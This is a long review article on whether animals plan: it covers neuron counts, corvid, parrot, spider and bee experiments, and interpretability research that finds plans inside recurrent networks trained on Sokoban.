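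Neurons may also not be equivalent across species. Pigeon neurons use about a third as much energy as mammalian neurons. Birds also have body temperatures of 40 to 42°C, several degrees above those of most mammals, and Güntürkün and colleagues suggest that the extra warmth may speed up signals in the brain. If so, two animals with the same number of neurons could differ in how much their brains compute each second.

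### Could neuron counts reveal how Tyrannosaurus behaved?

If neuron counts reliably predict behaviour, they should do so even for extinct animals. In 2023 Herculano-Houzel estimated the neuron counts of dinosaurs from the insides of their skulls, and argued that large meat-eaters such as *Tyrannosaurus rex* shared important features of cognition with monkeys and apes. Caspar and colleagues rejected this in 2024. Jensen and colleagues criticized that rejection in 2025, and Caspar and colleagues replied that December.

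Researchers infer a dinosaur's brain size from its skull, its neuron number from its brain size, and its behaviour from its neuron number. The first step is uncertain because in many reptiles the brain fills only part of the space inside the skull, and nobody knows how much of it a dinosaur's brain filled. The second depends on how densely the neurons were packed. *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* found that birds have brains about six times as large as expected for a reptile of the same mass, with denser neurons as well, so an estimate for a dinosaur depends heavily on whether its brain was more like a bird's or a reptile's. Herculano-Houzel and Caspar's team also used different statistics. According to *Phylogenetically informed predictions outperform predictive equations in real and simulated data*, only the equations of Caspar's team took into account how the species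 were related.

Caspar and colleagues accept that neuron counts correlate with some cognitive abilities, but consider the correlation too noisy to predict what a species does. They also show that body mass explains about 80% of the variation in forebrain neuron counts among mammals, about 90% among primates and about 60% among birds. Even humans and ravens have about as many neurons as one would expect for a primate or a songbird of their mass. Counting neurons therefore does not remove the body-size problem that the encephalization quotient was meant to solve. A very large dinosaur, for example, might have had many neurons because of its size rather than its intelligence.

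Caspar and colleagues find mixed evidence that individuals with more neurons perform better than others of their own species. Results from guppies bred for larger brains support a link, but a study of laboratory mice found none. In humans there seems to be a moderate effect that differs between the sexes.

Caspar and colleagues report that Jensen's team still regards forebrain neuron counts as the best available brain measure for predicting cognition in living birds and mammals. Caspar and colleagues think this conclusion is premature, because none of the 16 articles that Jensen's team cited for a close link between neuron counts and cognition had used neuron counts directly. Both teams agree that the estimates for dinosaurs are too vague to be used to infer how the animals thought.

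Jensen and colleagues also relied on the endothermic brain hypothesis, which has more to do with planning. According to the hypothesis, warm-blooded animals' need for a lot of food favoured those that could explore more efficiently by running complex simulations in their minds, and larger brains and denser neurons evolved along with this ability. Caspar and colleagues find the reasoning sound but see little support for it in fossils. Most extinct groups that were probably warm-blooded show no marked increase in brain size, and some meat-eating dinosaurs kept small brains for about 150 million years. Warm-bloodedness alone does not seem to have been enough to produce large brains.

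### Is cognition a general capacity at all?

Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, argue that the search for the best measure is misguided because cognition cannot be separated from sensing and moving. In their view, animals evolved to think about the world through the bodies they have. Researchers who rank species by brain size or neuron number usually treat cognition instead as a general computing capacity that takes input from the senses and directs the muscles, so a crow and an ape could have the same capacity in very different bodies.

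They compare the debate to arguing over whether an engine's size or its number of cylinders is the better measure of its design. Either may correlate with faster acceleration, but neither explains how the engine works, and using them to compare a car with an aeroplane makes even less sense. They think the problem is worse for intelligence, because acceleration is at least a real, directly measurable property.

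Part of their evidence comes from the visual system. A macaque's primary visual cortex is about half the size of a human's, but its later visual areas are only 14% as large. These later areas also take part in attention, working memory and handling numbers, so it is hard to separate vision from cognition. This is a problem for Ströckens and colleagues, whose argument requires a reasonably clear line between associative and sensory areas.

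MacLean and colleagues used the A-not-B task to compare self-control across species. A baby that fails this task can pass if an experimenter puts weights on its arms during part of the test, or stands it up instead of sitting it down. If the task measured only what the baby understood about hidden objects, these changes should not affect the result.

Barton and Barrett make a good case against ranking all animals on one scale of intelligence, but it is less clear that they undermine narrower comparisons. Planning is a specific process that an animal may or may not use for a given problem, and researchers can look for it without assuming it reflects a general capacity. Nor does their objection remove the link between pallial neurons and innovation in birds, though it gives reason to doubt that general computing power explains that link. Their other objection does affect planning, because behaviour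 that fits an explanation in terms of internal representations usually fits other explanations too. This is why disputes about what animals represent can go on for decades.

### Asking people to judge

AI Impacts, a project that studies how AI may develop, more informally compared birds and primates to see whether those with the same number of neurons are about equally intelligent, which would suggest that more than one brain design can work well. It compared the macaw with the squirrel monkey, which each have just over 3 billion neurons in the whole brain, and the grey parrot with the owl monkey, which each have about 1.5 billion.

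The project collected reports of how each animal and its close relatives behaved in the wild, then summarised them, hiding where possible whether the animal was a bird or a primate. In the main survey, 104 online workers rated how cognitively complex the behaviour seemed and how much each kind of behaviour revealed about intelligence. The analysis included only the 77 who had understood the instructions. Six people, including the survey's author, had rated longer summaries in a pilot.

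Overall, people rated the two animals with more neurons, the macaw and squirrel monkey, above the two with fewer, and did not consistently prefer birds or primates. Most of the difference came from tool use, which people considered the most informative category. The macaw and squirrel monkey had almost the same score for tool use, more than 3.5 points above the other two on a ten-point scale. Higher neuron counts were less clearly associated with higher scores in the other categories. In navigation and choice of shelter, the owl monkey scored 1.5 points above the macaw, which has twice as many neurons. In care of young, the three animals with enough data scored about the same.

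The tool-use result is doubtful. The survey classed grey parrots and owl monkeys as non-users of tools because no one had reported them using tools in the wild, but grey parrots do use tools in captivity, and biologists have studied both animals relatively little. Much of the information on grey parrots came from two sources by the same author. The raters were not experts, and nobody had checked the method against animals whose abilities are better known. AI Impacts acknowledges most of these problems and calls its results suggestive but inconclusive.

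Using whole-brain counts creates a further problem, because parrots have a much larger share of their neurons in the pallium than mammals do. At the average ratios for each group, a macaw would have about three times as many pallial neurons as a squirrel monkey. If pallial neurons are what matter, the macaw should have been rated well above the squirrel monkey. It was not, but with only four kinds of animal and such rough ratings, the comparison is weak evidence both against pallial counts and for whole-brain counts.

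## Do corvids, parrots, bees and jumping spiders plan?

An animal can act in a way that helps it later without thinking about the future. To show that it planned, an experimenter has to rule out simpler explanations. The animal may be acting on a current need, as when a bird gathers food because it is hungry now. It may be repeating something that was rewarded before. Or something it can see when it chooses, such as the food itself, may directly trigger the right action.

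Many experiments on animal planning are versions of the psychologist Endel Tulving's spoon test. According to *Neuroscientist's Behavioral Toolbox for Studying Episodic-Like Memory*, the name comes from an Estonian tale about a girl who dreams of a pudding she cannot eat because she has no spoon, then puts a spoon under her pillow in case the dream returns. An animal passes if it picks up a tool in one place and keeps it for a problem it will meet later, somewhere else.

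Some psychologists also require the animal to prepare for a need it does not yet feel, because the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis holds that only humans can do this. Bush and colleagues' definition of planning does not require this, so a thirsty mouse that compares two routes to water is planning, even though it wants the water now. An animal might also pass a spoon test without planning, by following a heuristic such as "take the object that has led to food".

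### Scrub-jays and tomorrow's breakfast

Jays store food and recover it later, so they are natural subjects for tests of planning. In *Planning for the future by western scrub-jays*, Raby and colleagues (2007) gave eight birds six days to learn about two compartments. Each morning, a bird was in either a compartment that always had food for the first two hours or one that never did. Food was plentiful for the rest of the day, but it was powdered, so the birds could not store it. On the sixth evening, they unexpectedly got whole items that they could store in either compartment. They put an average of about 16.3 items in the compartment without breakfast and 5.4 in the other, according to *Time in mind*, a review of research on how animals and people deal with time.

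In a second experiment, the jays got a different breakfast in each compartment (peanuts in one and kibble in the other, according to *Episodic memory in animals?*). They preferred to store each food in the compartment that had lacked it.

The design controls well for reward history, because the jays had never stored food in these compartments before the test and so could not have learned from recovering it that one was better than the other. But *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) describes another explanation, called compensatory caching. Jays may tend to store a food wherever they have seen little of it, which would spread out their supplies so that a thief raiding one place could not take everything. This tendency would produce both of Raby's results even if the jays were not thinking about the next morning.

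Amodio and colleagues designed an experiment in which the two explanations predict opposite results. Nine Eurasian jays visited three compartments in a repeating three-day cycle, while the food alternated between two kinds. Compartment A might have held macadamia nuts on two of a jay's three visits and peanuts on one, with peanuts due again on the next visit. A jay that foresaw this should store macadamias there, to have both, whereas a jay that evened out its supplies should store peanuts. The jays spread their food about equally over the compartments, which supports neither explanation, and they did so again in a second experiment that compared food with no food. This is only weak evidence against planning, because a jay would have had to combine two cycles of different lengths to predict the food, and a bird that can plan for breakfast might well fail at that.

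Raby's result has also failed to appear in another species. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* notes that Canada jays did not show it.

Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023), in *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, asked whether a simulated bird could produce such results without being able to imagine the future. Their model has levels of hunger, a memory for what it stored where and when, and adjustable tendencies to store food in particular places. The tendency to store food at a site grows when the bird successfully recovers food there and shrinks when the food is missing or spoiled. The tendency to store a particular food also grows slowly for any available site where the bird is hungry for that food. This second rule can explain the breakfast experiment, because a bird that has spent several hungry mornings in one compartment becomes more inclined to store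 food there, whatever it expects of the next morning.

Brea and colleagues applied the model to 28 published experiments, 11 of them on planning. With as many simulated birds as real ones, about half of the simulated experiments reproduced the most important statistical results, and with ten times as many birds, 85–90% did. A rival model that explicitly replayed past events to plan did no better. However, they adjusted the settings separately for each experiment, which gave the model a lot of freedom to fit the data, and no single set of settings could capture the differences between experiments. The results show that the jays' behavior can be explained without planning, but they don't rule planning out.

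### Ravens that saved tools and tokens

Storing food comes naturally to jays, so a specialised instinct might explain their success. To avoid this problem, *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (Kabadayi and Osvath, 2017) tested ravens on two tasks that have little to do with storing food. In one, a bird used a stone to open a device containing a reward, and in the other it exchanged a token with a person for food. Ravens do not habitually use tools, and nobody has seen them barter in the wild. Five hand-raised ravens took part, four in each task.

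The birds first learned what the stone or token was for, with five training trials on the stone and 35 on the token. They also learned that certain other objects were useless. In the tool task, the experimenters then showed the bird the loaded device when it had no stone. An hour later, in a different place, the bird could choose one object from a tray that held the stone and three useless objects. After a delay, it got access to the device. The token task followed much the same steps.

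| Experiment | Small reward on the tray? | Delay | Stone | Token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 15 minutes | Chosen and used in 79% of trials | Chosen in 99% of choices; 78% of those exchanged |
| 2 | No | 17 hours | Chosen and used in 89% | Chosen and exchanged in 96% |
| 3 | Yes | 15 minutes | Chosen in 74% | Chosen in 73% |
| 4 | Yes | Almost none | Chosen and used in 100% | Chosen and exchanged in 100% |

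In the first experiment, one female worked out in her ninth trial how to open the device without a stone. The 79% figure would otherwise be 86%.

Kabadayi and Osvath give two reasons to think the ravens were planning. Every raven chose the right object on its first trial in each task, before it could have learned from the test itself. In six of these eight trials, the raven later used the object. The ravens were also more willing to give up a small immediate reward when the larger one would come soon than when it was 15 minutes away. If they had just liked the stone itself, the delay should not have mattered.

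Redshaw, Taylor and Suddendorf objected the same year that simpler explanations remained. The right object was always the same one, and it had brought food many times in training while the useless objects never had, so a raven could succeed by taking whatever it valued most. A later experiment with children, which Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) describe in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, strengthens this objection. The children saw a problem and then chose between two objects they had come to value, only one of which would solve it. Those under five chose at random, although they could remember the problem. They might have appeared to plan if the only alternatives had been worthless objects.

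### What associative learning can reproduce

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, turned this objection into a simulation. Associative learning means learning links between situations, actions and rewards. In Lind's model an animal meets a situation S, takes an action B and arrives in a new situation S′. It keeps two kinds of memory. One, written v, is the estimated value of taking a particular action in a particular situation. The other, written w, is the value that a situation has acquired because of what tends to follow it. Food also has an inborn value, u. After each step, the animal updates both memories:

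Δv(S→B) = α × [u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B)]

Δw(S) = α × [u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

The learning rate α sets how far each memory moves towards what the animal has just experienced. To choose an action, the animal compares the v values of all the actions open to it:

probability of B = exp(β × v(S→B)) / sum of exp(β × v) over all available actions

A high β makes it nearly always take the action with the highest value, and a low β makes it explore more.

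The token task shows how this works. A raven sees the token, takes it, sees the person, gives the token and gets food. Lind set α to 0.2 and the food's value to 6. If w starts at zero and we ignore the small penalty that the model applies to each action, the sight of the person is worth 0.2 × 6, or 1.2, after one training trial. The token is still worth nothing, because the person had no value yet when the raven picked up the token. On the second trial, picking up the token leads to the sight of the person, which is now worth 1.2, so the token gains 0.2 × 1.2, or 0.24. Value keeps passing back along the chain, and after 35 trials both the token and the act of taking it are worth almost 6.

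Now the raven faces the tray for the first time, with the token and a small piece of food worth 2. With Lind's β of 1, it would choose the token about 98% of the time if these were the only two options. It chooses by comparing two stored numbers, and nothing in the calculation represents the person who will arrive in 15 minutes, even though the raven seems to be giving up food now for better food later.

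Lind ran 500 simulated ravens through the whole series of experiments. Like the real birds, they chose correctly far more often than chance, did somewhat worse in the third experiment and were almost perfect in the fourth. However, they did worse than the real birds with the stone, and their scores with the token fell less in the third experiment. The simulation also reproduced the lower scores of orangutans and bonobos in an earlier study, probably because the apes had less training and no chance to learn beforehand that the other objects were useless. When Lind removed w, leaving only a simpler kind of learning that responds to immediate reward, the simulated animals never learned to prefer the token and increasingly took the small reward.

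The model could also explain the effect of delay. In the experiments with a delay, a bird picked up the stone from the tray and got nothing, then picked it up again later and got food. Choosing the stone was therefore rewarded only every second time. In the fourth experiment, it was rewarded immediately every time. That experiment also came last, when the birds had had the most practice.

The first trials are harder to interpret. Training can explain why the ravens chose the right object, but they also had to keep it for 15 minutes. They did this by hiding it, which they had not done earlier in the study. Lind's model assumes that the animals already know how to hold on to objects. That is a fair assumption for a bird that hides food all its life, but it leaves part of the behaviour unexplained.

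Part of the dispute is about the word "planning". *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly* (Osvath and Kabadayi, 2018), a reply to the critics, defines flexible planning as making decisions about futures that one cannot currently perceive, in areas where one has no inborn tendency to act that way. Lind points out that the model's behaviour meets this definition, although the model cannot imagine alternative futures. By the definition that Bush and colleagues use, the model does not plan, because it is a set of learned heuristics that never forms a course of action or predicts where one would lead. Osvath and Kabadayi continued the argument in *A theory stuck in evolutionary and historical time* (2019), complaining that a theory of how animals understand time had misdescribed their results.

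Lind also argues that biologists underrate associative learning, pointing out that similar AI methods have beaten people at Go and chess. But those programs combined learned values with a search through possible future moves, so they don't show that learning can replace looking ahead. The Sokoban network also suggests that learning from reward can produce a system that plans. Showing that an animal learned a task by association therefore doesn't establish whether it plans when it acts.

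### Crows choosing between useful tools

A better test would offer an animal several tools that have all brought it food before, and vary which one it will need. Boeckle and colleagues ran such a test with New Caledonian crows. The team included Taylor and Suddendorf as well as researchers who had argued that birds do plan, and preregistered its methods.

They taught the crows to use a stick to get meat from a tube, a stone to open a box with a collapsing platform, and a hook to operate a food dispenser. Then they used the tube to teach the crows the order of events. A crow saw the loaded tube for one minute and moved to the next compartment. Five minutes later it chose one of five items: the three tools, a ball or a piece of food. Ten minutes after that it could go back to the tube. In the test, the crow saw either the box or the dispenser instead of the tube. It had never seen either in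 this sequence, and the stick, which had brought it the most food during training on the sequence, was now useless.

Nine crows began the training and four reached the test. They chose correctly in 9, 7, 7 and 3 trials out of 10, where random choice among the five items would give 2. Three of the four did clearly better than chance, even when the researchers counted only the three tools as real options. A fixed preference for one tool can't explain this, because the right tool changed from trial to trial. The simplest form of Lind's model predicts that the crows would pick the stick.

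A more elaborate heuristic could still explain the crows' choices. The crows already knew that stones go with the platform box and hooks with the dispenser. A crow that remembered the box for five minutes could pick the stone because the two belong together, without anticipating a return to the box. Boeckle and colleagues accept that they cannot completely rule out associative learning, and suggest a control in which an experimenter visibly removes or destroys the device before the crow chooses. A crow acting on the association should still take the stone, while one that foresees the next step should take the food. *New Caledonian crows' planning behaviour* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2021) later defended the study against criticism by de Mahy and colleagues.

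In *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019) tested whether crows can plan more than one step. In a metatool problem, an animal uses one tool to get another. In the main version, a crow had to use a short stick to pull a stone out of a tube, then drop the stone into a box to release meat. A second tube held another, useless stick. A wooden screen kept the crow from seeing more than one part of the problem at a time, so it had to remember what was where.

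Of 11 crows that began with this version, four reached the standard of 16 correct trials out of 20 almost at once, three needed up to 40 trials, and one needed 43. The researchers then mixed in trials in which the crow already held a stone and could take it straight to the food, and four of eight crows eventually managed this too. In a final experiment, both side compartments held the same tool, but in different devices, and the crows could get it out of only one. All three crows tested did this with a stick from the start, with 16 to 18 correct trials out of 20. When they had to start with a stone instead, only one reached the standard, and it needed more than 20 trials.

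Gruber and colleagues call this conclusive evidence that birds can plan several moves ahead while using tools. To check when the crows decided which device to go to, they excluded first-year trials in which a crow looked at one device while holding the tool and then went to the other. Two crows still performed above chance.

The results show that crows can remember hidden objects and use that memory to choose among actions. "Conclusive" seems too strong, though. The crows knew from training that sticks work in tubes and stones work in platform boxes, so in the final experiment a crow with a stick could succeed by going to the tube. In the trials where the crow could go straight to the food, it had previously got meat by dropping a stone into a box with meat in it, so that box would be the most attractive anyway. It would help to know whether crows can solve a problem in which the best-rewarded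 pairing of tool and device doesn't lead to the food.

### Cockatoos carrying two tools

Goffin's cockatoos are parrots with no special adaptation for using tools, though some in the wild use sets of tools to open fruit stones. Osuna-Mascaró, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible tool set transport in Goffin's cockatoos*, gave ten captive birds a box with a cashew behind a membrane. The birds needed a short, stiff tool to tear the membrane and a long, flexible one to reach the nut. Seven birds discovered how to use both, two of them within 35 seconds on their first trial.

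A cockatoo can use one tool and then another without a plan, by dealing with the membrane first and then responding to whatever it sees behind it. The researchers tested whether the birds knew in advance that they would need both tools by making them carry the tools to the box, eventually by flying upwards. Sometimes the box had no membrane, so the long tool was enough. Four of the five birds in this experiment carried both tools together at least once, and three did so regularly.

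In the hardest stage, a cockatoo named Kiwi, once he had begun to carry both tools regularly, took them on all 17 trials with the membrane and on only 5 of 16 without it. Pipin took both on all 22 trials with the membrane and on 11 of 22 without. Figaro, who had solved the original problem in 31 seconds, ended up taking both nearly every time with either box. That may be sensible if a second flight takes more effort than carrying a slightly heavier load.

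Kiwi's choices come closest to planning, since he seems to have prepared for the second step before taking the first. But the delay was short, and he could have learned over many trials to take both tools whenever there was a membrane. The experiment is better evidence of how quickly some parrots invent solutions than of how far ahead they plan.

### Jumping spiders that choose a route

*Portia* is a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders, often by taking long detours. Tarsitano and Jackson (1997), in *Araneophagic jumping spiders discriminate between detour routes that do and do not lead to prey*, put *Portia* on a raised platform from which it could see its prey and two routes, only one of which led to the prey. To take either route, the spider first had to climb down to where it could no longer see the prey. The spiders usually took the correct route, even when they had to begin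 by moving away from the prey or walk past the start of the other route.

In *The execution of planned detours by spider-eating predators*, Cross and Jackson (2016) extended this to 15 species from the group of jumping spiders that includes *Portia*. Each spider began on a tower surrounded by water, which these spiders avoid. From the tower it could see two boxes, one containing prey, and a walkway leading to each. Once it left the tower, it could no longer see the prey. All 15 species chose the right walkway significantly more often than the wrong one.

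These experiments are good evidence against two of the simpler explanations. The spiders had no training on the walkways, so they could not have learned which one led to the prey, and the prey was out of sight when they reached the turning. The experiments do not rule out that the spiders were acting on a current need, since they want the prey throughout, but that matters only if planning has to be for a future need.

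How the spider chooses is less clear. A jumping spider's sharpest eyes see only a small part of the scene at a time, so it has to inspect a route piece by piece. In *Scanning and route selection in the jumping spider Portia labiata*, Tarsitano and Andrew (1999) recorded where spiders looked before they set off, and found that they came to look more at a complete route than at one with a gap. This could result from a fairly simple routine in which the spider follows a path with its eyes from the prey outwards, goes back and tries another if the path breaks off, and then heads for the start of the complete path.

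If *Portia* works this way, it seems reasonable to call the process a limited form of planning, because the spider checks whether each of several routes would get it to the prey and acts on the result after the prey has disappeared. The routine may be inherited, but that wouldn't rule out planning, since any animal inherits much of the machinery it uses to plan. Evidence that the spider just walks towards the last thing it looked at, without ever evaluating a route, would count against planning. These two explanations are hard to distinguish in experiments with only two walkways. Adding more routes, with dead ends at different points, would make it easier.

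### Bumblebees that roll balls

Loukola and colleagues (2017), in *Bumblebees show cognitive flexibility by improving on an observed complex behavior*, trained bumblebees to roll a small ball to the centre of a platform for sugar water. Of the other bees, some watched a trained bee do this, some watched the ball being moved by a hidden magnet, and some found the ball already at the centre with the reward. The bees that had watched a trained bee learned best, and those that had not seen the ball move learned worst.

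In the demonstrations, the trained bee always moved the farthest of three balls, because the experimenters had fixed the nearer two in place. When the observers were tested with all three balls free to move, they usually rolled the nearest one. They also succeeded with a ball of a different colour. They had therefore learned something more general than the demonstrator's movements.

The experiment shows flexible learning about a goal, which is impressive in an insect, but it is not good evidence of planning. A bee may have learned from watching that a ball at the centre brings sugar water, and then used the first ball it came across, without comparing the balls or predicting that the nearest one would take less effort. To show planning, the bees would have to do as the spiders on the tower did and choose between actions whose consequences they could only find out by looking ahead.

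### Narrow and broad planning

Chittka and Niven (2009), in *Are Bigger Brains Better?*, put a honeybee's brain at about one milligram and fewer than a million neurons. Bumblebees are close relatives with brains on a similar scale. People often say *Portia* has about 600,000 neurons, but that figure is hard to trace to an actual count and is best treated as a rough guess. A raven's pallium alone has over a thousand times as many neurons as a honeybee's brain.

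Chittka and Niven argue that large brains differ from small ones mostly in having larger neurons, which larger animals need, and more copies of the same circuits. The extra copies provide finer senses, more storage and the ability to process more things at once. Simulated networks suggest that abilities such as telling small numbers apart may need very few neurons. On this view, an insect's brain can't hold as much as a crow's but may be capable of the same kinds of computation.

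Perry and Chittka (2019), in *How foresight might support the behavioral flexibility of arthropods*, apply a similar idea to looking ahead. A moving animal has to tell changes in its surroundings from changes caused by its own movement, and it can do this by predicting how its movements will affect what it senses. Perry and Chittka suggest that a basic form of foresight grew out of such predictions. They also speculate that recognising a goal and predicting which actions lead to it may take less machinery than storing a separate routine for every situation. Hubinger and colleagues similarly argue that search can be a compact substitute for many heuristics. However, predicting the next instant is much easier than comparing whole courses of action.

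The spiders are a good reason to ask separately whether an animal ever plans and in how many kinds of situation it can do so. *Portia* seems to plan routes to prey, but nothing in these experiments suggests that it could plan which tool to save for tomorrow. This is narrow planning. People can plan broadly, in that they can plan a route, a meal or a retirement, often with no previous experience of quite the same problem.

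Narrow planning can require little computation. With two walkways, the spider has only two courses of action to compare, and it does much of the comparison by tracing each walkway with its eyes. It then has to remember little more than which way to go. If even a modest version of the planning explanation is right, planning doesn't always require a large number of neurons, and a low count cannot show that an animal does not plan.

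Neuron counts may have more to do with the range of situations in which an animal can plan. To plan in a new kind of situation, an animal needs to know what it could do there and what would follow, and storing that knowledge for many situations should take more capacity. Güntürkün and colleagues report that pigeons have trouble applying a rule to new situations, which fits this idea.

Even the crows' planning, if it was planning, had limits. Gruber's crows made an average of about 31 errors in one stage of training before they could choose between tools in different hidden compartments. They also did better when they started with a stick, which New Caledonian crows use in the wild, than with a stone. The range of problems an animal can plan for is therefore hard to measure fairly, because it may fail a new problem either because it can't plan in that situation or because it lacks the practice,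 the eyesight or the right kind of beak.

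## What has been found inside small networks that plan?

In animal experiments, researchers see which tool a crow picks up or which walkway a spider takes, and have to infer what led to the choice. With an artificial network, they can record every activation, change one, and run the same situation again. Several teams have used these methods to look for plans inside small networks that solve puzzles and play board games.

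### Sokoban and the DRC network

Most of this work uses Sokoban. The player moves around a small walled grid and must push four boxes onto four targets. The player can push a box but not pull it, so a mistake may be permanent. A box in a corner, for example, is stuck because the player would have to stand inside a wall to push it out. A badly placed box can also block the way for the others. A heuristic such as "push the nearest box to the nearest target" may work on an easy board but make a harder one unsolvable many moves before the failure becomes obvious. Networks usually train on about 900,000 computer-generated levels and are then tested on new ones, so they can't succeed by memorising solutions.

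In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked whether a network could learn to plan without any part designed for planning. Their network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), is recurrent, meaning that it carries activations from one step to the next. These form grids of the same shape as the board, so each square has its own set of activations.

A DRC(D, N) has a stack of D layers and runs through the whole stack N times before each move. Each run is called a tick. If s stands for the network's activations, i for the current board and f for one run through the stack, then a network with N = 3 computes

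new s = f(f(f(s, i), i), i)

The weights in f are the same each time. Increasing D therefore adds parameters, while increasing N adds only computation.

Guez and colleagues trained these networks by reward alone. A network earned 10 points for solving a level and 1 for each box it put on a target. It lost 1 point for taking a box off a target and a small amount for every step. After a billion steps of training, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of new levels. A large ResNet, a deep network that has no recurrence and passes each board through its layers once, solved 96%. Three networks with built-in structure for planning solved between 56% and 84%.

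In *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024) trained their own DRC(3,3), with 1.29 million parameters, and ResNet, with 3.07 million. The DRC solved more of the ordinary levels (99.3% against 97.9%) and many more of the hardest ones (42.8% against 26.2%), so parameter count would rank the two networks in the wrong order. At points in training where the two designs did equally well on ordinary levels, they also did about equally well on hard ones, so the gap on hard levels is not evidence that the DRC has a particular advantage on them.

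Comparing different versions of the DRC helps separate the effect of parameters from that of computation:

| Network | Layers with their own weights | Runs through the stack per move | Total layer runs per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(1,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DRC(1,9) | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| DRC(3,3) | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| DRC(9,1) | 9 | 1 | 9 |

DRC(1,9) has as many parameters as DRC(1,1) but runs its one layer nine times. Guez and colleagues found it less effective than DRC(3,3), which also makes nine layer runs but has more parameters. DRC(9,1) makes nine layer runs with even more parameters. It learned more slowly at first but eventually overtook DRC(3,3) on medium-difficulty levels, solving 94% against 91.5%. More parameters therefore helped when the number of layer runs stayed the same. But the ResNet scored lower, so parameters alone are not enough. Guez and colleagues concluded that both capacity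 and repeated computation matter.

### Extra time to think

A network that only maps each board to a move should gain nothing from extra time on the same board. Guez and colleagues tested whether extra time helped trained networks by making them stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while their activations kept updating. The DRC networks then solved about 5% more of the medium levels. A simpler recurrent network, whose activations were not laid out like the board, did not improve.

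Garriga-Alonso and colleagues found nearly the same effect. Six extra steps raised the success rate on medium levels from 76.6% to 81.3%, and waiting longer did not help further. With the extra steps, the network solved some levels it had previously failed (6.9% of all medium levels) but failed others it had previously solved (2.2%).

In one level, the network without extra time began by pushing a box one square to the right, which made it impossible to get another box onto its target. With extra time, it dealt with a different box first and solved the level. This seems fairly typical. In levels that the network solved only with extra time, it took longer to place the first three boxes but placed the last one sooner, as one would expect if it otherwise acted too hastily.

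The network also seems to have learned to give itself extra time to compute. It sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Most of these circles begin in the first five steps of a level, and about three-quarters of them disappear when the network gets six steps to compute before moving. When Garriga-Alonso and colleagues replaced circles with the same number of steps standing still, the network made exactly the same moves as before for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. The computation during the circle therefore seems to matter more than the walking.

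None of this proves that the network plans. It might need several ticks just to spread information across the board or to settle a conflict between heuristics. To rule out these explanations, researchers had to find the plans inside the network.

### Reading and changing the plan

Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) and looked inside it for two kinds of information about each square of the board: the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each answer is up, down, left, right or never. They trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict these answers from that square's 32 activations. A probe scores each answer by multiplying every activation by a weight and adding the results. With five answers and 32 activations, it has only 160 parameters, too few to solve the puzzle itself.

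These probes did far better than probes given the board instead of the network's activations. Adding the activations of neighbouring squares made little difference, so the network seems to store what it will do at a square in that square's own activations.

When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once from one tick to the next, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels the network first planned a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. In others it changed which box should go to which target. Bush and colleagues take these changes as signs that the network evaluates its plans. This is the least rigorous part of their case, because it relies on inspecting examples from levels they designed to make the plans easy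 to see.

They also held the network still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and the probes' predictions became more accurate over that time. This shows that the plan was getting closer to what the network later did, not necessarily that it was getting better. But extra time also helps the network solve more levels, so improvement is the natural explanation.

The strongest evidence comes from causal interventions, in which researchers change a network's activations and see whether its behaviour changes as predicted. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long way round, and another 200 in which a box could. The network normally chose the short way. To change its plan, they used the probes in reverse. If w is the set of weights that a probe uses to recognise "never", then adding w to a square's activations should make the network represent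 that it will never use that square:

new activations = old activations + w

They did this along the short route and added the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as a success if the network solved the level by the long route.

| Layer changed | Long route for the player | Long route for a box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 56.2% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 72.7% |
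| 3 | 98.8% | 80.6% |

Random changes of similar size succeeded about 28–34% of the time for the player's route and 4–32% for the box's. In the examples that Bush and colleagues examined, the rest of the decoded plan also switched to the long route, which suggests that the network had replanned. However, they marked the short route as "never" at every step, which continually pushed the network away from that route.

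Bush and colleagues also tested the network after every million training steps for the first 50 million. The better the probes could read its plans, the more extra levels it solved when given more time to compute. This is only a correlation, but the plans probably have something to do with the benefit from extra time.

Similar plans appeared in DRC(1,9), which has only one layer's worth of recurrent weights, and in DRC(9,1), although the smaller network solved fewer levels (84.9% against 94.2%). A 24-block ResNet also seemed to plan. It can't repeat its layers, so it refined its routes from one layer to the next. These preliminary results suggest that different designs can learn to plan in Sokoban and that very few parameters may be enough.

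### How the network builds a route

Probes can show that a plan exists without showing how the network makes it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly explains how the DRC(3,3) trained by Garriga-Alonso and colleagues makes its plans. The network's activations form 96 grids, known as channels, each with one number per square. Many are easy to read without a probe. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number at a square means the network will push a box right from there.

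Taufeeque and colleagues counted 59 "path channels", which hold future movements. Some cover roughly the next ten steps and others the more distant future. This separation lets the network plan to push one box down through a square and, much later, another box rightward through the same square, without the two plans interfering.

To check that these channels hold the plan, they repeatedly erased what a channel had carried over from earlier steps, while still letting it respond to the current board. This cut the solve rate by 57.6% when done to the 59 path channels, but by only 10.5% when done to the other 37. The larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference, because clearing 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

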